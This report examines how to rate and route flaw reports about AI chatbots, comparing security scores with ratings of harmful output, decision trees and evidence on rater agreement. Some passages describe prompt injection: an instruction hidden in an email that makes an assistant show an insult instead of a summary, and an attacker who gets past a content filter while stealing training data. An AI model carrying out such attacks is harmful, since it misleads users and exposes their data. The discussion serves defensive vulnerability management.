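Almost anyone can get a chatbot to say something rude, whereas finding a bug that lets attackers steal data takes skill. Suppose a chatbot holds 100 million conversations a day and one in 100,000 contains an abusive reply. That would be 1,000 abusive replies a day. If one in ten of the users who received them complained, there would be 100 complaints a day about abuse alone.

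Security teams have little spare capacity. In July, the CVE Program (2026) held an online forum that drew more than 700 registrations from 70 countries. Participants described sharply rising workloads that they would struggle to sustain, along with duplicate reports, false positives and AI-generated reports of flaws that do not exist. The increase they described comes from people using AI to find bugs in ordinary software. Complaints about abusive replies would add to it.

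A severity rating is a partial remedy for this problem because it is meant to help people decide what to read first. Microsoft's two categories can keep a report out of the queue, but they cannot rank the water plant above the slur. Longpre and Appel also propose standardising the reports. Each would identify the system, explain how to reproduce the flaw and include tags to help with prioritising. For harmful output, it would ideally state how often the output appears for relevant prompts, so that a vendor could handle 100 complaints about one behaviour as a single finding. They also propose a coordination centre to receive reports and pass them to the companies and agencies concerned.

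These measures would shift some of the work to the centre, where somebody would have to read the reports. An ordinary user upset by a chatbot is also unlikely to measure how often the problem occurs, so a form that suits researchers could exclude the people most likely to notice slow harms such as the delusion.

Vendors can reduce the load on their security teams by sending safety reports elsewhere. Eight of the vendors in the disclosure study already do so, through a separate form, an email address or a reporting button in the product. Security staff can then concentrate on attackers, while people who understand harassment or mental illness read the safety reports. This division of labour is sensible, provided that the second team has the authority to get problems fixed. Piao and colleagues found that these channels offer no rewards, which suggests that vendors may value safety reports less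 than security reports.

Separate channels for security and content problems can also leave each team seeing only part of an attack. *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (Chang, Saade and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an attacker who uses prompt injection to get past a content filter while also stealing training data. A content team might see only the offensive text, and a security team only the stolen data. Cisco's framework therefore puts both kinds of problem in one catalogue, with 40 attack techniques, 112 more specific variants and 25 categories of harmful content. Testers can combine the techniques with the content categories, for instance by checking whether each known type of jailbreak can produce each type of content.

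A shared catalogue makes it easier to route a report but doesn't rate its severity. Chang and colleagues mention severity levels for threats to agents' tools and to the AI supply chain. They don't rank the content categories, and they list profanity and terrorism in the same group of 16.

Published vulnerability records give little idea of how many safety reports to expect. Maugeri (2025), in *AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs*, used a system of AI agents to classify about 128,000 CVE records from 2021 to 2025. About 2,000 of them (1.57%) concerned AI. Two-thirds of those were traditional vulnerabilities in the AI supply chain, such as in the software used to build or run models. The other third, 0.52% of all records, involved attacks on AI systems themselves, such as the attacks in NIST's taxonomy.

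Trend Micro's *Fault Lines in the AI Ecosystem* gives a newer, higher count than Maugeri's. It identified 6,086 vulnerabilities affecting AI systems among 330,239 records (1.8%), including 2,130 from 2025, about a third more than in 2024. Trend Micro used its own definition and a longer period, so the two totals are not directly comparable.

The pattern Maugeri found fits NVIDIA's view that most flaws worth cataloguing lie in the software around a model, but it arises partly because of the catalogue's rules. Harmful text rarely qualifies for an identifier, so its near absence from the records is not evidence that it is rare or that security teams could easily handle the reports if the rules changed.

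### A judgement about speech that looks like a measurement

A severity number may make an opinion look like a fact, though none of the three companies gives this as its reason. Suppose an assessor reads a satirical leaflet about a religious leader, decides that it is hateful and rates it 8.1. A manager who sees the number in a list of software flaws may assume that it rests on the same kind of evidence as the others. If a contract requires the supplier to fix everything rated above 7.0 within 30 days, the supplier must change what the model will write because of the assessor's view of satire.

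People could exploit this deliberately. Cattell and colleagues warn that some reports on ethical issues, particularly political speech, may serve the reporter's own agenda. For example, a model might criticise each of two parties in 50 of 1,000 replies. A supporter of one party could submit only the 50 genuine replies that criticise it, making the model look biased even though it criticises both parties equally often.

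Changing who decides and what they publish is a better answer than saying that CVSS scores are opinions too. Those scores do rest on experts' judgements, but the experts were ranking software flaws, and security specialists agree on those more readily than citizens agree on satire. Cattell and colleagues propose an independent panel to which a reporter can appeal if the vendor rejects a report. The panel can ask the vendor for a fairer sample and examine confidential data that the vendor doesn't want to show the reporter. In the example of the two parties, it would ask for all 2,000 replies and find no difference.

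It is too early to put much trust in the panel. When its designers published the idea, they planned to try it at DEF CON, a hacker conference, in 2024. One of them explains in AI Village's *Coordinated Flaws Enumeration* that the original paper says little about the drawbacks because the process was "untested". Panel members would also bring their own politics to disputed cases.

Assessors can limit the false authority of a rating by separating what they measured from what they judged. Others can check how often a reply appears and how many people could see it, but whether it is hateful is a judgement, which a written reason supports better than a decimal score does. For contested political speech, it may be safest to record the facts and give no severity rating.

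A company that declines to rate content still makes judgements about speech. When Microsoft places a report of hate speech in scope, it has decided that the text may be hateful, but it need not state in its classification how confident it was or how much harm it expected. Rating the content would let others examine those judgements.

### One abusive message, requested and planted

An abusive message telling the reader that they are worthless and that nobody would miss them can show where security ends and content policy begins.

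In one version, the reader asks a chatbot to insult them as cruelly as it can, and it does. In the other, the reader asks an assistant to summarise an email in which an attacker has hidden an instruction, and the assistant displays the same insult, word for word, instead of a summary.

A user who asks for the message breaches the provider's content policy at most, but an attacker who plants it in someone else's session also breaches a security policy, because a stranger has no right to give orders to another person's assistant. Google's reason for excluding jailbreaks no longer applies, since the attack affects another person's session. NVIDIA could attribute the flaw to the application, which treated text from an email as a command. Microsoft lists an attacker's influence over a model's output among the impacts of prompt injection.

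CVSS also scores the two insults differently. The requested insult scores 0. For the planted one, an analyst could reasonably record a Low loss of integrity, because the attacker has replaced the summary. If the attack is otherwise easy but depends on the reader asking for a summary, it then scores 4.3 (Medium) under version 3.1.

Now suppose the attacker plants a harmless joke about a penguin instead.

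| | The reader asked for it | An attacker planted it |
|---|---|---|
| Insult | No security breach; harm depends on the reader | Security breach; possible harm to the reader |
| Penguin joke | No security breach; no harm | Security breach; almost no harm |

The planted joke also scores 4.3, because the attacker has done the same thing to the system. The objectors are right that the difference between the columns is a security question, which an analyst can settle without judging the words. But the rows differ in harm, which the triad doesn't help an analyst assess.

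A security breach does not always cause more harm than a content failure. If the person who asked for the insult was close to suicide, it could do more damage than the same insult planted in the inbox of someone who laughs it off. If the chatbot produced the insult unprompted while helping with a recipe, the finding would belong with the content team because there was no attacker, but the reader would be just as shocked as the victim of a planted message.

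Separating security from content policy therefore determines which team receives the report, but not how urgent it is. Even a security team that handled only planted messages would have to consider their wording, or ask a colleague to, before it could prioritize the insult over the joke.

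## Should security and safety harms share one score?

A company that rates the planted insult for both the security breach and the harm to the reader could merge the two ratings into one number or publish them side by side. It could also keep the security score and add a safety flag that doesn't change it, or replace scores with a decision tree, a short series of questions that ends in an action.

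### One number: average or maximum

Suppose the company rates every finding from 0 (no harm) to 4 (the most severe harm) on four scales: confidentiality, integrity, availability and safety. It receives two reports about its chatbot on the same morning.

- Report A: an attacker can read and edit some users' saved conversations, and the attack briefly slows the service.
- Report B: the chatbot tells anyone who asks that two common medicines are safe to take together, although the combination can kill. Nobody has attacked anything.

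| | Confidentiality | Integrity | Availability | Safety | Average | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report A | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1.25 | 2 |
| Report B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 1.0 | 4 |

Report A ranks first by average rating, and report B ranks first by maximum rating. The eight ratings are the same in both cases, so which report an engineer opens first depends only on how the ratings are combined.

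The average is unsound because it treats the steps on these scales as equal, when the numbers are only ranks. A 4 is worse than a 2, but not necessarily twice as bad, and the step from 3 to 4 may be far larger than the step from 0 to 1. CERT/CC makes the same point about the ratings in SSVC, which analysts can put in order but can't subtract or divide.

Suppose the company renumbers its five levels as 0, 1, 2, 4 and 8, which keeps them in the same order. A's average is still 1.25, but B's rises to 2.0, so B comes first even though nobody has reassessed either report. Ranking by the maximum puts B first under both sets of numbers.

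The maximum has its own weaknesses. It treats a 2 for confidentiality as about as bad as a 2 for safety, so whoever writes the definitions has to make sure that's true. It also ignores all but the worst rating, so a report with four 2s ties with a report that has one 2 and three 0s. The company can break such ties by comparing the next-highest ratings.

Adding ratings is easier to defend on a multiplying scale like CJS's, but the designers then need evidence that the multiples are right.

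### Weights, minimum levels and stops

A company that prefers averages could give safety more weight. With equal weights, safety counts for 25% of the total and A scores higher. At 30%, with the other three scales sharing the rest equally, B scores higher, by 1.20 to 1.17. B overtakes A when the weight on safety passes 5/17, or about 29%.

Testing the chatbot can't show whether 25% or 30% is correct, because the weight expresses how many leaked conversations the company would accept to prevent a death. AIRA-F's double weight for physical safety is also a value judgement. Someone who sees only the total score can't tell that anyone made such a judgement, let alone dispute it.

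Even equal weights favor security, which gets three-quarters of the total weight because three of the four scales concern it. If the company merged those three scales into one, using the worst of the three ratings, A would average 1.0 and B 2.0.

Another remedy is to set a minimum total, such as at least 3 for any report with a safety rating of 4. This lifts B from 1.0 to 3 and puts it ahead of A. The value judgement is explicit, but the total becomes very sensitive to one rating. If a rater gave B a 3 for safety instead of a 4, its total would fall from 3 to 0.75.

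An automatic stop instead sets the total to zero whenever one chosen scale is at zero. If an intact triad triggered the stop, B would get 0, as it does under CVSS. If a safety score of zero triggered it, A would get 0 even though strangers can read users' conversations. A stop makes sense only if the other scales don't matter when the chosen one is at zero. CJS roughly meets that condition, because a jailbreak that gives attackers nothing new does no extra damage by being easy to use.

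### Separate scores

If the company publishes separate security and safety scores, using the worst of the three security ratings as the security score, report A scores 2 for security and 0 for safety, while report B scores 0 for security and 4 for safety. The company then doesn't have to weigh privacy against human life until both reports need the same engineer and it must decide which to handle first.

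A report that is at least as bad as another on both scales, and worse on one, should still go first. But that rule doesn't rank A against B, and a manager with 50 reports will face many such pairs. The manager may then apply private weights, which are even harder to challenge than published ones.

### A flag that leaves the score unchanged

The supplier's Safety entry in CVSS 4.0 is a flag of this kind. If the company adds a similar flag to its security scores, A keeps its score and gets no flag, while B scores 0 and gets a flag. Old and new scores remain comparable, and contracts that refer to a particular score still work.

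However, a team that sorts its queue by score will find B at the bottom. The flag helps only if somebody looks for it, and people often neglect optional information. Wixey notes in *Prioritizing patching* that the optional temporal ratings in CVSS 3.1 rarely appear in vulnerability databases. *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies* (Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 196 CVSS users. Only 55% used the optional scores at work, although 70% wanted to adapt the base score with at least one of them.

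### A decision tree

CERT/CC's *Representing Information for Decisions About Vulnerabilities* argues that "decisions are not numbers". A company has to choose an action, such as repairing a flaw today or next month, and a score of 7.4 is not an action. The severity rating is also uncertain when a score is near the boundary between two ratings. The designers of CVSS aimed for accuracy within half a point, so CERT/CC calculates that a flaw scored 8.9, just inside High, has about a 40% chance of being Critical. In its view, numbers are more useful when data are available and people agree on how to measure, and vulnerability management meets neither condition yet.

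A tree for the company's chatbot might have two questions:

1. Could the behaviour plausibly kill or seriously injure someone? If so, restrict the feature today.
2. If not, can an attacker reach other people's data or take control of the service? If so, repair it within two weeks. Otherwise, wait for the next planned release.

B exits the tree at the first question and A at the second. Ordering the questions is the same kind of value judgement as choosing a weight, but anyone can read the order and object to it.

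A decision tree can't rank two reports that end at the same action, and it grows quickly as scales or levels are added. Four scales with five levels each have 625 combinations, compared with 81 for three levels and 16 for two. CERT/CC warns that extra detail can cause errors in the decision, so designers have good reason to use few levels.

### Whether security raters agree

In their main survey in the winter of 2020–21, Wunder and colleagues asked each participant to score four vulnerabilities with CVSS 3.1. Nine months later, 59 of the participants scored two of the same vulnerabilities again, mixed with two they had not seen. Of these 59, 68% changed their severity rating for at least one vulnerability. About 35% to 55% changed their rating, depending on the vulnerability. Of the 118 repeated ratings, 27 went up and 24 went down, so the raters had not simply become stricter.

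Using the official documents during scoring improved accuracy, but more years of experience with CVSS did not. About 30% of participants had never read the documents. Some worked backwards from the score they wanted. One participant chose "physical" as the attack vector for a minor weakness to lower the result to Low. Another was reluctant to choose None for confidentiality because the resulting 0 seemed too low.

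These results concern an older version of CVSS. People split roughly 60–40 on the Scope rating regardless of the flaw, and version 4.0 has dropped that rating. But the researchers deliberately focused on ratings that depend little on context, and the impact ratings drew far more complaints about missing context.

CERT/CC found a similar contrast when it tested the first version of SSVC. In *Evaluation of the Draft Trees*, six analysts rated nine vulnerabilities from the same written information, both as suppliers and as customers. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance), was 0.807 on whether attackers were exploiting the flaw and 0.679 on technical impact, but only 0.122 on harm to safety.

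Part of that gap comes from the method. Safety had five levels and technical impact had two, and this kappa counts a small difference as complete disagreement. No two analysts were more than two levels apart on safety. However, five of the six had helped to write the system, so outsiders might agree even less. CERT/CC then improved its guidance but did not repeat the test.

### Whether people agree on harmful replies

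Two recent studies measured agreement among mental health experts and got very different results. Both used Krippendorff's alpha, another measure on which 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, had three psychiatrists rate 360 replies by AI models to invented messages about mental health. The psychiatrists had a written five-point scale and a 90-minute training session, but their agreement on the severity of potential harm was close to chance (alpha = −0.001). Across all the factors they rated, they disagreed more about replies on suicide and self-harm than about replies on attention disorders.

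Interviews suggested that the three psychiatrists disagreed about principles. One cared most about avoiding direct harm, another about whether the reply would keep the person seeking help, and the third about the person's culture. Jafari and colleagues argue that averaging such ratings produces a standard that none of the experts holds.

The alpha makes the disagreement look worse than it was. Most severity ratings fell near one end of the scale, which lowers alpha, and the average deviation was only about half a point. The paper is also inconsistent about which end of the harm scale is dangerous.

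*AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, 2026) reports an alpha of 0.77. Three clinicians rated each of 90 simulated conversations between a chatbot and a user, and many of the users were at risk of suicide. The clinicians filled in a 30-item form about specific behaviours, such as whether the chatbot offered crisis resources, rather than judging harm as a whole. The worst behaviour then set the rating on each of five dimensions, which is the maximum rule again.

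The most common disagreement was still between the best rating and the worst. A maximum rule can cause this, because a single lapse that only one clinician notices can move that clinician's rating from best to worst. The clinicians worked for the company that developed the form, and they got feedback between rounds, which probably helped them agree. Even so, the contrast suggests that people agree more easily on what a chatbot did than on how bad it was.

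Raters may also agree more on how harms rank than on how severe each one is. In *DisaBench* (2026), a study of harms to disabled people, four raters ranked the categories of harm almost identically, with a correlation of 0.99. They agreed only moderately on the severity scales, with alphas from 0.43 to 0.56, and one rater's median rating for harm was 2 while another's was 4. In *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026), most disagreements were between "not at all harmful" and "mildly harmful", and almost none were extreme.

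Agreement can also depend on the model. *Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models* (2025) reports an alpha of 0.799 overall but 0.534 for Claude Sonnet 3.5's replies. Agreement depends on the raters too. For *PluriHarms* (2026), 100 people rated 150 prompts, many chosen because people were likely to disagree about them. The raters' education and experience of toxic content helped explain who disagreed.

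Small disagreements between raters matter little if the company uses a few broad levels, but much more when a minimum level depends on whether a rater chose 3 or 4.

### AI models as raters

Models can rate far more replies than people can. In *Chain of Risk* (2026), two models and three people rated 80 samples from 1 to 5. For samples of models' reasoning, a model and a person chose the same level 85% of the time, and two people did so 81% of the time. Bentley and colleagues found that models given the clinicians' form matched the clinicians' consensus well, with alphas from 0.77 to 0.82. But those models missed 15% to 23% of the ratings the clinicians placed in the most harmful category.

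High raw agreement can be misleading. The model in *MHSafeEval* (2026) agreed with experts on whether counselling dialogues were harmful 78% to 87% of the time, yet kappa was only 0.33 to 0.39. If most samples are harmful, a judge can often match the experts just by calling nearly everything harmful.

Some automated judges also mistake willingness for harm. *HarmMetric Eval* (2025) describes one that gave the maximum score to replies that agreed to a dangerous request but contained nothing useful. A rater measuring uplift should score those replies zero.

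Models have done worse at scoring ordinary security reports. *Narratives Mislead* (Feng, Li and Zhang, 2026) tested eight older models on 240 bug bounty reports whose severity the vendor and the finder had already agreed on. With the best prompt, the models chose the right severity label for 49.6% of the reports, while always answering "Medium" would have been right for 39.2%. Every combination of model and prompt overrated the severity of at least 45% of the reports.

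The researchers trace the errors partly to how people write reports. Finders describe what a flaw could lead to, and the models score that possibility as if it had happened. In one case, a newer model inferred an account takeover that the finder had never claimed and gave a score of 6.1. When the researchers separated the finder's claims from the observed effects, the same model gave 4.2. Safety reports need the same separation, because a tester may have seen one bad reply and described a death it could lead to.

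Models can also rate risks too low. In *Evaluating the Reliability of Multiple Large Language Models in Risk Assessment* (2026), five models rated cybersecurity risks 1.66 points lower on average than human experts did. Jafarikhah, Thompson and colleagues (2025) found in *From Description to Score* that models tend to get the same vulnerabilities wrong, so combining several doesn't help much. This is another reason to be cautious about the scores that Mansour Bahar and Wazan gave 56 attacks by averaging three models.

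A decision tree such as SSVC doesn't remove the problem either. In *Prompting the Priorities*, Al Haddad, Ikram and colleagues (2025) had four models answer SSVC's questions for 384 vulnerabilities, and all four tended to overstate the risk.

### Who rates, who repairs and by when

| Design | Who rates | Who repairs | Which deadline applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| One number | One team, for every kind of harm | The number doesn't show | The one set for that total |
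| Separate scores | Security staff and safety specialists, each for their own scale | The team whose scale is affected, or both | The shorter of two |
| Flag | Security staff, with a safety check | Security staff, unless a rule sends flagged reports elsewhere | The one for the score, unless flagged reports have their own |
| Decision tree | Whoever can best answer each question | The team named at the end of the branch | The one at the end of the branch |

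A single score is harder to produce than it looks, because it requires a team that can judge both a database leak and advice about medicines. Few security teams can do that. Separate scores let specialists judge only the harms they understand, but the teams then have to coordinate. Reports such as the planted insult need both teams, so the company has to name one person who is responsible for closing the report.

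A flag needs a rule for what happens next. Without one, B keeps the deadline for a score of 0, which is usually no deadline. A decision tree takes the most work to design because managers have to agree on deadlines and owners in advance, but it leaves the least to argue about when a report arrives. CISA attached a recommended timeline to each outcome of its 2022 tree.

Whatever the design, the company should record who gave each rating. *The Cathedral and the Bazaar of Software Vulnerabilities* (2026) found that different types of organisation tend to score vulnerabilities differently under CVSS.

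### Matching the design to its use

A decision tree is the best choice for triage because the team needs to know what to do today, and a short tree with broad levels can still work when raters disagree somewhat. Within a branch, the team can start with the reports that affect the most people.

Public disclosures should give separate security and safety scores, each with a written reason, because the vendor doesn't know its readers' priorities. A hospital may care most about B and a law firm about A, and separate scores let each apply its own priorities. If an existing database has room for only one score, a flag is a reasonable stopgap.

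Separate scores also help in talks with a government. In the dispute over Fable 5, they could have helped Anthropic and US officials agree on the jailbreak's breadth and focus on how much it helped attackers. With a single total, either side could have offset a bad rating on one scale by arguing for a better one on another. If the government wants a threshold for intervening, it can set a minimum level on the scale that measures the gravest harm.

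A single score is still useful for a narrow task, such as checking whether a chatbot's advice about medicines is safer than in the last version. A bug bounty that pays by severity also needs a single level, which should be the higher of the security and safety ratings so that whoever found B earns more than whoever found A.
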